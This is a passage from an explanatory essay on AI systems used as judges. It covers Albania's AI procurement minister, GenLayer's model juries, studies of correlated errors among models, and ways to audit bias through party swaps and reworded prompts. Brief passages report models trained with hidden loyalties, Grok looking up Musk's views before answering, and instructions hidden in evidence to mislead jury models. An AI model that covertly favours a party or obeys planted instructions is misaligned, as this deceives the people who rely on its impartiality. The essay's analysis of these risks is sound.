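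Users noticed the clumsy edit in May because questions about baseball got answers about South Africa. An edit that changed only close verdicts about one company would produce no such oddities, and each verdict would come with plausible reasons.

A preference can also appear without any instruction. When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, users saw that it sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before answering controversial questions. xAI explained that because the model could identify xAI as its developer, it looked up what xAI or Musk had said to align itself with the company.

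Grok's users could see those searches, but a developer, or an employee acting alone, might be able to build in a preference that leaves no such trace. Researchers have deliberately trained models with hidden loyalties, which make a model favour a particular person or organisation in some situations and behave normally in all others. Ordinary tests can miss a hidden loyalty because they may not include a situation that triggers it. These experiments are evidence that hidden loyalties are possible, but they give no reason to think any AI judge now in use has one.

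### Albania's AI minister

The Albanian government has made a bold public claim that software can take corruption out of official decisions. On 11 September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would become minister for public procurement. Diella had started in January as an assistant on the government's website for online services. As minister it would assess every bid independently and objectively, according to *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025), by the law firm Akin. Akin adds that the constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent adult citizens, so people regard the appointment as symbolic.

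DW reports that Rama promised public tenders would be "100% incorruptible". His reasoning was close to Hall's. In a speech quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*, he said that Diella "has no personal interests".

However, the people who build and run a system can have interests of their own. Pérez's *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* (2026) explains that Albania's National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI) created Diella with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The agency also runs most of the state's digital services. In December 2025, a court placed its director and deputy director under house arrest at the request of SPAK, the special prosecution office for corruption and organised crime. Prosecutors accuse them of helping a criminal group rig the agency's tenders. IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces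 corruption investigation* (2026) reports that the alleged kickbacks included cash hidden in wine boxes, and that the authorities have ordered the seizure of more than €40 million in assets.

IntelliNews notes that the tenders under suspicion did not include Diella's own development. There is also no sign that Diella ever chose any bidder, corrupt or not. The case matters here because of how the alleged scheme worked.

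Vox News' *Emirton Suli's testimony in SPAK* (2026) reports that a procurement official told prosecutors that tender criteria arrived ready-made from an email address that concealed the sender, and that staff approved them without changes. He suspected that bidders had written some of the documents themselves. According to him, a former deputy director shut out competitors by requiring a certificate that only some companies held, and also supplied the names of the companies to invite. The witness added that the agency did not publish its secret procedures, which made them easier to manipulate.

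A court may reject these allegations. But if they are true, an honest evaluator would not have stopped the scheme. A model that checked every bid for the certificate would have correctly excluded the same competitors every time. It would also have made the result look fairer than a committee could, since nobody could accuse the model of taking a bribe.

The alleged group is also accused of suppressing appeals, which an incorruptible first decision would not prevent. According to Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI*, prosecutors say it forced companies to drop complaints that could have changed the ranking of the bidders. They also suspect that the group had a technology entrepreneur kidnapped and threatened with death to make him withdraw appeals against more than a dozen tenders, IntelliNews reports.

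The investigation was still open in November 2026. IntelliNews reported in August that prosecutors had charged the director and deputy director but had not indicted them. Tirana Times' *Was a Key National Security Institution Penetrated by Organized Crime?* (2026) reports that in the same month police arrested a businessman whom prosecutors consider a central figure. The High Court has since released the former director, Mirlinda Karçanaj, from house arrest. According to Top Channel's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSH-it sërish në SPAK* (2026), she must report to the judicial police twice a month and may not leave the country.

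It is still unclear how much Diella will decide. Koha's *Albania created “Diella” to fight corruption*, which summarises a New York Times article, reports that in January 2026 Diella was mainly helping people apply for government services. It was expected to start summarising bids soon, to help assess which bidder was best qualified. The same article cites German experts who credited the AI ministry with more efficient and impartial tender decisions, which seems inconsistent with a role that had not yet begun. Abc News' *Fondet do gjurmohen nga tenderi te fiskalizimi* reported on 7 October that the use of AI in public procurement would start that autumn. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that in November Rama announced a second assistant, Gjoni, to work alongside Diella.

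Briefly's *Albania, Europe's laboratory where AI combats (or hides) corruption* quotes members of the opposition asking whom the police would arrest if Diella, the AI minister, made a mistake or facilitated fraud: "The programmer?" It also quotes Rama as saying that Diella will process data quickly and will not make final decisions. Rama's answer keeps a person responsible, but it weakens his original promise. If people make the final decision, it hardly matters that the software has no personal interests, because those people may have their own.

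The government says Diella's decisions will be auditable. Auditors could check whether Diella applied the criteria correctly. To detect the scheme the witness described, they would also need to know who wrote the criteria, who chose which companies to invite, and why some bidders withdrew their appeals.

### Public instructions, refusal and scrutiny

Defenders of AI judges can fairly say that human judges pose all these dangers too, and that a written prompt at least makes the rule visible. In Hall's scheme, traders can read the model's instructions before they bet, whereas nobody could know what UMA's voters intended. This works well when readers have money at stake, time to study the prompt and access to the model.

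Outsiders cannot check the instructions when the author keeps them private, as happened with the humanities grants until the grantees sued. Authors sometimes have a decent reason for secrecy, since bidders who know exactly how a model scores their documents can tailor them to score well. Even when the instructions are public, their effect may not be obvious. A sentence about missing receipts looks like ordinary prudence, and someone has to run the model with and without it to find the 30 disputes whose verdicts it changes.

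Hall's other protection is that traders can refuse a contract: "If they don't like the setup, they don't trade." In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, these traders have a good fallback, because they keep their money and can look for a fairer contract elsewhere. A creator whose terms are too one-sided will lose customers, and competition between creators could make prompts fairer.

By the same reasoning, refusal gives little protection in some cases. A builder whose main customer is the Albanian state cannot easily decline to bid, and a policyholder may learn how the insurer's judge works only after years of paying premiums.

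Even traders may find refusal harder if Hall's plans succeed. He wants the industry to develop standard combinations of model and prompt, so that trading concentrates in contracts that people understand. A trader who dislikes the standard would then have to move to a smaller market with fewer buyers and sellers. Suppose a bet is worth six cents a share to her in the main market and one cent in the small one. Whoever writes the standard prompt can impose a bias that costs her almost five cents a share without giving her a reason to leave.

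Standard prompts make scrutiny easier, which may be the best argument for a written rule. Journalists had to analyse blockchain records to find out which of UMA's voters had bets on the outcome. If thousands of contracts shared one prompt, a single careful reader could find a fault in it and warn everyone. That reader could be a journalist or any of the many people who each lose a little because of the fault.

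That advantage shrinks if every contract has its own prompt, since nobody will read thousands of them closely, or if the prompts are updated often. Stigler's argument also applies to the reading itself, because the companies that gain most from a rule will follow its drafting most closely and comment on each version.

In the insurer's case, a consumer group could pay the $5,000 for an inquiry on behalf of all the policyholders. If the insurer let it see the files, the group could rerun the year's 1,000 disputes without the sentence about receipts and identify all 30 verdicts that changed.

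## Does a panel of different models cancel the bias?

A court that doesn't trust any single model could ask several and follow the majority. If one model leaned left and another leaned right, their biases might cancel. A buyer also couldn't steer the verdicts by choosing one convenient model. GenLayer, a blockchain project, is building AI juries on this idea, and its documentation cites a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785.

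### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose an odd number $n$ of jurors vote yes or no, each is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

If $p$ is above one half, this probability rises towards 1 as the jury grows. When each juror is right 82 per cent of the time, a jury of three is right 91 per cent of the time, a jury of five 96 per cent and a jury of nine 99 per cent.

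The theorem fails if the jurors are wrong more often than right on the kind of case before them. If nine independent jurors are each right 40 per cent of the time, their majority verdict is right only 27 per cent of the time, so voting makes errors more likely.

Independence is hard to achieve. Once you know the right answer, learning that one juror got it wrong must not change the probability that another did too. Jurors who all read the same misleading newspaper don't meet this condition, even if they never speak to each other.

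### A jury of language models

GenLayer's contracts can put questions to language models and read the web. Validators, the operators whose computers check the blockchain's transactions, act as the jury. GenLayer describes the procedure as follows:

1. One validator, the leader, runs the contract and proposes a result.
2. The other validators run it independently and submit encrypted votes, so they cannot copy each other.
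3. The validators reveal their votes, and the network accepts the result if a majority agrees.
4. Anyone may appeal before a deadline, which brings in a larger jury.

An appellant must post a bond, according to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*. New validators join the original ones, and the number doubles with each further appeal until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part. A case starts with five validators and can reach 1,000, according to GenLayer's *Announcing Testnet Bradbury*.

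Each validator chooses its own model, so five jurors may run five different models or happen to run the same one. The rewards could push them towards the same one, because validators who vote with the majority earn money and those in the minority pay a penalty. GenLayer points out that in a large appeal it makes sense to run the most powerful model available, since it is most likely to agree with the majority. If validators agree on which model is best, they all have a reason to use it. UMA's token holders have a similar incentive to predict each other's votes.

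GenLayer knows that its juries need models whose errors are independent. It has suggested paying a bonus for rarely used models, but in January 2026 it was still working out how to measure the correlation between models. It also counts as diversity the use of different random seeds and different settings for temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

A panel has one clear advantage over a single judge, which is that someone who hides instructions to the models in the evidence has to fool most of them instead of one. GenLayer concedes that some attacks work on every model, and it lets validators filter or rewrite what their models receive.

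The main network had not launched by June 2026, when GenLayer's *Networks* listed only test and development networks. GenLayer planned another test network and a round of security audits before launching it. Some projects were already using a centralised simulation of the system for live applications.

Internet Court uses these juries to settle disputes between AI agents, which are programs that make deals for people or companies. A consortium of 27 companies led by the GenLayer Foundation launched it as an open standard on 10 July 2026, according to The Sociable's *GenLayer, 26 companies launch Internet Court for AI agent disputes* (2026). For example, one agent might claim it delivered a dataset that the other considers incomplete. If they can't agree on who should get the money, both submit evidence and the jury decides.

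### When opposed leanings cancel

Opposed leanings cancel only if a panel has about as many models on one side as on the other. The model in the middle determines a majority vote, so one conservative model does little to offset four progressive ones.

Suppose a case is so close that each model follows its political lean, and 60 per cent of the validators run left-leaning models. A random jury of five would rule for the left about 68 per cent of the time, and a jury of several hundred would do so almost every time. By Condorcet's jury theorem, appeals to larger juries therefore make the verdict follow the lean of the whole pool more reliably, which hurts a party appealing against that lean.

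If the pool of validators were split exactly in half, neither side would have an advantage on average across many cases. But each verdict would depend on which validators happened to be on the jury, so random variation would replace the bias.

Popular models may not differ much politically, since they learn from much of the same text. American raters placed nearly all of them on the left, but the Swedish researchers placed most near the middle, so a panel's political balance depends on the country and the issue as well as on the models.

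### Nine judges and two votes

Political lean is only one thing that models share. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how often models from different companies make the same mistakes. Nine models from seven families judged how two short texts relate, for example whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. This resembles an oracle's task of checking a claim against a news report. Kohli drew 1,000 items from each of three datasets and took the majority answer of 100 people as correct. In a fourth test, RewardBench, the models chose the better of two chatbot answers.

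To express the overlap in a single number, Kohli used a formula from survey statistics. Suppose each of $n$ judges makes errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl[1+(n-1)\rho\bigr].$$

For $m$ independent judges it would be $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

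$$m = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}.$$

Nine judges are worth nine votes when the correlation $\rho$ between them is 0, two when it is 0.4375, and one when it is 1. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.440 on RewardBench, so nine judges are worth about two votes there. The correlations on the other datasets were somewhat lower.

| Dataset | Average correlation | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge | Predicted with independent errors |
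|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.391 | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 0.354 | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 0.328 | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 0.440 | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

Adding more judges of the same kind would hardly help. As $n$ grows, the number of effective votes approaches $1/\rho$, which is about 2.56 on MNLI. If the errors of GenLayer's validators were this strongly correlated, five validators would provide 1.95 effective votes, and expanding the jury to 1,000 would add only about 0.6.

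Choosing models from different companies did not reliably prevent correlation either. The three most correlated pairs on MNLI all came from different companies, led by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.60. Gemini and Meta's Llama 4 Scout had a correlation of only 0.16, so those two were worth 1.72 independent votes, most of what all nine models provided. Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels and adding randomness to the answers barely changed the panel's correlation on MNLI. Asking the models to reason step by step raised it to 0.456, which suggests that they also reason in similar ways.

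Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 of the MNLI items, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time, whereas independent judges would almost never all choose the same wrong answer.

The comparison with the best judge is a little unfair to the panel, because Kohli could identify that judge only by checking the correct answers. A buyer without them might pick an average model. Kohli's error rates for MNLI put the average judge at 67.5 per cent. The panel beat that by 4.5 percentage points, which is a real benefit for a court that cannot tell which model is best.

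Some of the errors are also debatable. Kohli deliberately took a third of the items from those on which people disagreed most. On the 51 MNLI items where all nine judges were wrong, an average of 35 per cent of people had given the panel's answer. This would do little to reassure a trader in the suit contract, since nine models may all adopt a reading of "suit" that most people reject.

The shared errors also leaned toward contradiction, a bias that no vote among these nine judges could have corrected. In 26 of those 51 items, the judges answered "contradiction" where most people did not, although it was the right answer for only 16.5 per cent of the whole sample.

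Kohli's models are old by late 2026. Newer models' mistakes aren't necessarily more independent, though there are surely fewer of them. Kohli's panel was most accurate on RewardBench, where it was also equivalent to the fewest independent votes.

### A small gain on real contracts

Kota got a more favourable result with the Kalshi questions than Kohli, whose panels usually did worse than their best member. The vote weighted by confidence beat the best of Kota's three models, DeepSeek V3, by one percentage point, and a simple majority vote beat it by half a point.

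One likely reason is that Kota's models were almost equally good, with accuracies between 81.2 and 82.4 per cent. Combining equals costs little, but weaker judges can outvote a stronger one. Suppose one judge is right 90 per cent of the time and two others 70 per cent, and their errors are fully independent. The majority is right when the best judge is right and at least one of the others agrees, or when the best judge is wrong and both of the others are right:

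$$0.9\,(1-0.3^2) + 0.1 \times 0.7^2 = 0.868.$$

The panel is less accurate than its best member even when the members' errors are uncorrelated. On SNLI, Kohli's best judge was much more accurate than the panel, so a similar effect probably lowered the panel's accuracy beyond what shared errors did.

Kota's gain is also too small to be sure of. The weighted vote got about 12 more questions right than DeepSeek. Kota calls the improvement significant, but the reported tests compare the combination methods with each other, not with DeepSeek. The published error rates imply that the simple majority corrected DeepSeek on about 25 questions and wrongly overruled it on about 19, a difference that chance could easily produce.

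Both studies found that the models' errors were not independent. Kota's three models had error correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69, so they count as only about 1.4 independent votes under Kohli's formula. Their majority was right 83 per cent of the time, but should have been right about 91 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. All three models were wrong on 114 of the roughly 200 questions that the majority got wrong.

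The models all tended to answer "No" when the evidence was incomplete. One question asked whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law would cut at least $800 billion from Medicaid. The models found figures that added up to about $825 billion, but all three answered "No" because no source confirmed that the bill had become law. The correct answer was "Yes". In each of Kota's four main examples of failures common to both systems, the models answered "No" to a question whose answer was "Yes". Holders of "Yes" would have lost in all four cases under any method of counting the votes, though four selected examples cannot show how common this is.

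The models' shared search results probably made their errors more alike. When the results omitted an announcement that the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, every model missed it. GenLayer's validators run the contract separately, so they might find different pages and make more varied mistakes. But if someone planted a false story in a source the contract named, all the validators would read it.

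Letting the models discuss their answers did not help. In a second system, each model read the others' reasoning and could change its answer, and the final accuracy was only 76.1 per cent. Kota attributes the drop to confident models persuading others to abandon correct answers. That happened, but the discussion changed only 88 of 3,567 answers, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better, so it cannot explain most of the drop. The models must have been less accurate before the discussion began, possibly because their prompts were different.

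The panel was most useful for showing where the models disagreed. The majority answer was right 88 per cent of the time when all three models agreed, but only 58 per cent of the time when they split. Accuracy reached 97.9 per cent on the 563 questions where the models agreed and were also highly confident. An exchange could settle those questions automatically and send the rest to people. This would do less to protect a party harmed by a bias the models share, because they may all confidently give the same wrong answer.

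### Better ways to count the votes

A majority vote treats every juror as independent. If three of five jurors are near copies of one another, it may be better to count them as one, so that two independent votes for "No" outweigh three copied votes for "Yes". *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, by Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, develops this idea with equations that physicists first used to describe how neighbouring atoms in a magnet influence each other. The paper proves that methods which assume independence can choose the less likely answer even when each judge's accuracy is correctly specified, and that adding judges does not always fix this. Its own method did better than the older ones on three real datasets.

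Taking the median score instead of the average can protect a jury against a few faulty members. If four judges give a bid 7 points and a broken one gives it 100, the average is 25.6, but the median is still 7. *RoPoLL*, by Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, uses a more elaborate version of this protection that tolerates corruption in up to half the jury. With 30 per cent of the scores corrupted, its jury of three small models beat the best single judge, which was almost 18 times as large as the three combined.

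These methods can help when some judges copy votes or a minority is faulty, but most of Kohli's panel often made the same mistake. Kohli tried two established alternatives to majority voting, and they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy expected if the judges' errors were independent. Weighting the judges by their correlations closed 21 per cent of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel less accurate on AlphaNLI. Setting those weights also required cases with known answers.

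### The instructions every juror receives

Suppose a jury had perfectly balanced models with independent errors. They would usually still receive the same prompt and rubric. Let $b_i$ be juror $i$'s own lean on a case, and suppose the author's wording pushes every juror by the same amount $a$. If a court combines the jurors with any weights $w_i$ that add up to one, the panel's lean is

$$\sum_i w_i (b_i + a) = \sum_i w_i b_i + a.$$

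The right weights can make the first term zero, but $a$ remains whatever the weights are. Taking the median doesn't remove it either, because shifting every juror by $a$ also shifts the median by $a$. Some models will respond to the wording more than others, but a panel asked whether each grant relates "at all" to DEI would still be answering Fox's question.

GenLayer's juries are a partial exception, because validators may rewrite the text before their models read it. Rewriting could dilute the contract author's influence, but then the parties could no longer be sure that the jurors had received the instructions the parties had agreed to. The contract's author can also write the criteria another model uses to decide whether two jurors' answers match.

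Internet Court's *internetcourt* (2026) describes a test version from March 2026 in which the agent that creates an agreement writes the claim to be judged, the guidelines for the jury and the rules on what evidence each side may submit. The other agent can accept the agreement or decline it.

The jury may find for either side or declare the case undetermined, and an undetermined case sends the money to the creator. Returning the money is a defensible default because the creator put it up, but it puts the burden of proof on the other party. The sample guidelines tell jurors to lean towards "undetermined" when the evidence is ambiguous, and describe this as a result where neither party prevails. If 1,000 different models followed that advice in an ambiguous case, they would all send the money to the creator, who wrote the agreement.

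## How can impartiality be tested and the author's power limited?

Anyone who reads Internet Court's sample guidelines can work out that an "undetermined" verdict helps whoever created the agreement. Most biases are harder to spot by reading, so an auditor has to run the judge on cases and count how often each side wins.

Suppose an auditor collects 200 old disputes, each between a large company and a small one, over problems such as late deliveries and unpaid invoices. The large company is sometimes the buyer and sometimes the seller. The auditor has the model, the prompt and the rubric, and can run the model as often as necessary.

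### Rerunning the cases and swapping the parties

The auditor first reruns every case without changing anything. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three independent runs, with caching switched off so that the server can't return a stored verdict. In this audit, all 200 verdicts are the same in every run, which rules out noise between runs but not bias.

For the swap test, the auditor exchanges the two companies' names and descriptions and leaves the evidence unchanged. If the buyer had the better case before the swap, the buyer should still win after it. In 176 cases, the same side, buyer or seller, wins both versions. In the other 24, the same company wins both versions, once as the buyer and once as the seller. That company is the large one in 20 cases and the small one in four.

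If the judge had no preference between large and small companies, each of the 24 changes would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 20 to 4, in either direction, is

$$2\sum_{k=0}^{4}\binom{24}{k}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{24} = \frac{2 \times 12{,}951}{16{,}777{,}216} \approx 0.0015,$$

or about 0.15 per cent. Statisticians call this a two-sided sign test.

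Because the verdicts are perfectly reproducible, none of the 24 changes can be noise between runs. Some of the cases may still be so close that any change to the text would flip them. The auditor can check this by replacing one large company's name with another's and counting how many verdicts change. But verdicts in close cases should flip in both directions about equally often, so they would not explain a split of 20 to 4.

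The large company wins 216 of the 400 verdicts (54 per cent) across both versions of all 200 cases. A judge that ignored identity would give it exactly half. At that rate, a large company with 1,000 similar disputes would win about 40 more than it should.

Even if no verdict had changed, the true rate of change could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent (the upper end of a 95 per cent confidence range), or 1,500 cases for a judge that decides 100,000. With only six changes, a five-to-one split would prove little, since chance produces a split at least that uneven about 22 per cent of the time.

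The swap test also misses any bias that works through the evidence. If a rubric counts missing paperwork against a party, small companies that keep worse records will lose more often, and swapping the parties won't reveal this because the same paperwork is still missing. Some parties cannot be swapped at all. For example, a passenger and an airline cannot trade places in a dispute over a cancelled flight, because a passenger cannot cancel an airline's flight.

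### Changing the words and the rubric

To test the wording, someone other than the prompt author writes 19 alternative versions of the instructions with the same meaning, before seeing any verdicts. The auditor runs the original and the alternatives and counts the large companies' wins under each. If the author chose the original wording without regard to results, it is no more likely than any other version to give large companies the most wins. The chance that it gives them more wins than all 19 alternatives is therefore at most one in 20, or one in 100 with 99 alternatives. This test could expose an author who privately tried many wordings and kept the most convenient. It would not expose a question that is slanted in its meaning, since any faithful rewording of Fox's question about DEI would still be about whether a grant relates to it "at all".

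The rubric needs a different treatment, because alternative rubrics are supposed to differ in meaning. The auditor could ask a buyers' association and a sellers' association each to write a rubric they would defend in public, then run the cases under both. A verdict that stays the same under every rubric does not depend on the author's discretion. Where the verdicts differ, the auditor learns that the choice of rubric decided the case, but not which choice was right. The associations also have an incentive to submit extreme rubrics, to make the existing one look bad or to shift the debate.

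Updating a model can have the same effect as rewriting its rubric. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI*, by three people from the dispute resolution company Kleros, describes an experiment with 99 customer complaints against Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Kleros's crowdsourced jurors had decided the complaints. The experimenters gave two models the same instructions and decision rules as the jurors. ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer three times and Claude Opus 4.7 did so 14 times, which was closer to the jurors' results.

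They then ran the same complaints through the next version, Claude Opus 4.8, and 11 verdicts changed. Ten switched from favouring the customer to favouring the exchange, and one switched the other way. By the same sign test, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance only about 1.2 per cent of the time. The newer version put a stricter burden of proof on customers. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 to a card dormant since 2022, and the exchange offered no evidence that the customer had authorised it. Opus 4.7 treated this as strong evidence of fraud. Opus 4.8 accepted that the exchange's defence was weak but ruled that the customer had not proved the claim.

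The experiment cannot show which version was right, and Kleros has a commercial interest in how people settle disputes. But the result is a good reason to repeat an audit whenever the model changes.

### Counting errors on each side

Where old cases have known answers, the auditor can count how often the judge wrongly decides against each side. Gensyn suggests paying "bias bounties" to outsiders who find patterns in an AI oracle's mistakes. Tests on old cases are limited by the quality of the known answers. The model may also have read about the cases in training, and cases with agreed answers are probably easier than the ones people will dispute.

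The share of verdicts that match the known answers can make a useless judge look good. If 180 of 200 old contracts settled as "No", a judge that always answers "No" is right 90 per cent of the time. Norman and colleagues therefore recommend reporting Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where $p_o$ is the share of cases in which the judge matches the known answer, and $p_e$ is the share it would match by luck, given how often the judge and the known answers each say "Yes" and "No". For the judge that always answers "No", both are 0.9, so kappa is zero. The correction matters in practice too. On the MT-Bench comparisons of chatbot answers, a judge with 85 per cent agreement has a kappa of only about 0.48.

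Kappa still does not show which side the errors hurt. If half of 1,000 contracts are on events that happened, a judge that makes 45 mistakes against holders of "Yes" and five against holders of "No" has a kappa of 0.90, and so does a judge that makes 25 mistakes against each side.

Besides kappa and repeated runs, Norman and colleagues' "Minimum Viable Validation Protocol" has three steps:

- Show each pair of answers in both orders and report the position bias.
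- Test the judge on at least two benchmarks, one based on people's preferences and one on objectively correct answers.
- If test-retest reliability exceeds 0.95, check that position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

This protocol takes few resources and is a sensible minimum for checking models that grade other models' answers, but an adjudicator needs more testing. The protocol swaps the order of the answers but not the identities of the parties, and it doesn't require other wordings, other rubrics or separate error rates for each side. A judge that gave the first answer 59 per cent of the wins would also fall within its limit of 0.10, which would be intolerable if claimants always went first. The advice to use two benchmarks also applies to adjudicators. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of 21 models on MT-Bench but one of the lowest on JudgeBench, so a judge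 that does well on invoices may do badly on insurance claims.

Even when every correct answer is known, someone has to choose which error rates to compare. Suppose 80 per cent of large companies' claims and 50 per cent of small companies' claims are valid, and the judge wrongly decides 10 per cent of valid claims and 10 per cent of invalid claims from each group. By that measure it treats the two groups equally, but about 31 per cent of the large companies' refused claims are valid, compared with 10 per cent of the small companies'. Statisticians have proved that, outside special cases, an imperfect judge cannot equalise all of these rates when one group has a higher share of valid claims than the other.

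### Questions without a true answer

Nobody can count errors when there is no right answer, as in the suit contract. Rerunning, swapping and rewording still work as tests, but they cannot show whether the judge's idea of a suit is too strict or too loose.

One substitute is to measure how much people disagree. If 95 per cent of a large sample called the outfit a suit, a judge that said otherwise would be hard to defend. If only 55 per cent did, neither verdict would be a clear error, and the problem would be the contract's terms. A contract could pay in proportion to the responses, giving "Yes" 55 cents on the dollar. But the author would still have to decide whom to ask, and tailors and traders might give different answers.

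Gensyn mentions peer prediction, a family of schemes that pay people based on how their answers compare with others', designed so that honest answers should earn the most. It warns that the guarantees depend on everyone answering at the same time without communicating. UMA's voters debate on Discord, so they would not meet that condition.

### Limits on the author

Disclosure is the easiest way to limit an author's power. Wolters Kluwer proposes that the record of each case identify the model and its version, just as it identifies a human arbitrator. An author could also be required to publish every rejected draft and test run, which would show whether they had tried 20 wordings and kept the best. But if the model's weights are public, the author can run the tests on a private computer without leaving a log.

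A rule against authors holding stakes would stop a market maker from writing a prompt and then buying "No" shares. The rule is hard to enforce where people trade anonymously. It also covers only financial interests, so it would not have applied to Fox, who had no bet on the humanities grants.

Requiring both parties to agree on the instructions works best before there is a dispute. Two companies of similar strength do not yet know which of them will sue, so both have reason to want a fair judge. Once they are in a dispute, each can test a proposed prompt on its own case and reject any that would make it lose. Commercial arbitration can avoid such deadlocks by having each party strike names from a list and rank the rest, after which the institution appoints the arbitrator whom both rank highest. Parties could choose among approved models and prompts in the same way. Requiring agreement does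 little for a customer who must accept a company's standard terms, because the company chose the instructions.

A public lottery could also pick one of several approved prompts after the evidence is in. If the insurer got its sentence about missing receipts into one prompt out of ten, it would change about three verdicts a year instead of 30 and save $30,000 instead of $300,000. However, a party may lose only because of the draw, and the lottery achieves nothing if the same person wrote all ten prompts. Running all ten and sending the case to a person whenever the verdicts differ would avoid deciding cases by luck, but it needs ten times the computing and enough people to decide those cases.

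In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project tried public participation in drafting on a larger scale. In their experiment, Collective Constitutional AI, about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on principles for a chatbot, casting 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. The researchers turned the widely supported statements into a constitution and trained a model on it. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own, but it put more emphasis on objectivity and impartiality. The model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's version and was about equally capable.

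The researchers still had to recruit the participants, merge similar statements and rewrite them as training instructions. They also left out statements that divided the public. Leaving these out is reasonable when setting a chatbot's general behaviour, but a judge's rubric has to settle the questions on which people disagree, such as who bears the burden of proof.

Public input has since had a modest effect on the rules at Anthropic and OpenAI, and both companies have kept the final say. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights from the experiment to the constitution for Claude 3, but its own staff wrote most of the much longer constitution it published in January 2026. In 2025 OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about its rules for model behaviour and changed some of those rules.

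Expiry dates force people to review a set of instructions, which is useful if its effects become clear only after a few hundred cases. However, Romer and Rosenthal's point about fallbacks applies to the renewal. If the alternative to renewal is having no judge, the parties will accept a prompt they dislike. The author can also use each renewal to add a sentence.

An appeal to a human can correct any kind of mistake, including one nobody foresaw, but only for those who appeal. Suppose that in disputes between small and large companies, 20 small companies and four large ones have wrongly lost. All four large companies can afford to appeal, but only five of the small ones can, and all nine win. The number of wrong verdicts falls from 24 to 15, but all 15 favour large companies.

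### What the law asks of a judge

English law distinguishes actual bias, where a judge is prejudiced, from apparent bias. Actual bias is hard to prove, so parties mostly argue apparent bias. Under the test the House of Lords set in *Porter v Magill* (2001), apparent bias exists if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the tribunal was biased. American federal judges must similarly withdraw from any case in which their impartiality "might reasonably be questioned".

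A financial interest can disqualify a judge without any inquiry into its effect. In 1852 the House of Lords set aside the Lord Chancellor's ruling in favour of a canal company in which he owned shares, although nobody thought the shares had influenced him. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the US Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case was paid $12 for convicting the defendant.

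These tests concern whoever decides the case. A model owns no shares, so it passes the financial test. That test does not cover the prompt's author unless a court treats the author as part of the tribunal. An argument against doing so is that legislators also write rules for others to apply, and the law does not disqualify them for having interests. But legislators face elections and independent judges interpret their words, whereas a market maker who writes a prompt also chooses the model that interprets it. If the market maker had tested the prompt privately and bet on the result, an informed observer would very probably see a real possibility of bias.

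A dispute involving the restaurant chain Hooters may be the closest precedent. Hooters required employees to take complaints to arbitration under rules it had written. Even the arbitrator chosen by the employee had to come from a list Hooters had compiled, and Hooters could change the rules without notice. In 1999 a federal appeals court refused to enforce the arrangement, calling it "a sham system unworthy even of the name of arbitration". The rules themselves were one-sided, so the court did not need to find that any arbitrator was prejudiced. A worker or customer who had to accept a company's slanted prompt could make the same argument, though it would be harder for traders who had read the prompt and bet anyway.

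The law allows more latitude for a judge's general outlook. In *Republican Party of Minnesota v. White* (2002), the US Supreme Court distinguished bias for or against a party from preconceptions about legal issues, and said that having judges without such preconceptions was neither possible nor desirable. A strict view of the burden of proof, like Claude Opus 4.8's, might count as a legal preconception even if it nearly always helped the company.

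Swap tests, which repeat a case with the parties' names exchanged, could give courts better evidence of bias in an automated judge than they have had about human judges. A record of rulings against one kind of party is weak evidence of bias, because those rulings may have been correct. A human judge cannot be reliably tested with the same case twice, because the judge may remember the original.

### The American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator

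The American Arbitration Association, a nonprofit that administers private arbitration, already uses an AI adjudicator with a person in charge. Its announcement, *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025), introduced the system for two-party construction disputes decided on documents alone. According to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025), the association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with experts' help. The system now also takes commercial cases.

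Two documents, the American Arbitration Association's *AI Led Arbitration Rules* (2026) and the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator*, set out the process:

1. Both parties agree to use the system, and the claimant pays $2,500.
2. The parties submit their arguments and evidence. The AI summarises them, and the parties can correct or comment on the summaries.
3. The AI selects a human arbitrator from the association's roster.
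4. The AI analyses the main issues, with the arbitrator's feedback, and drafts an award with brief reasons.
5. The arbitrator approves, edits or rewrites the draft and signs the final award.

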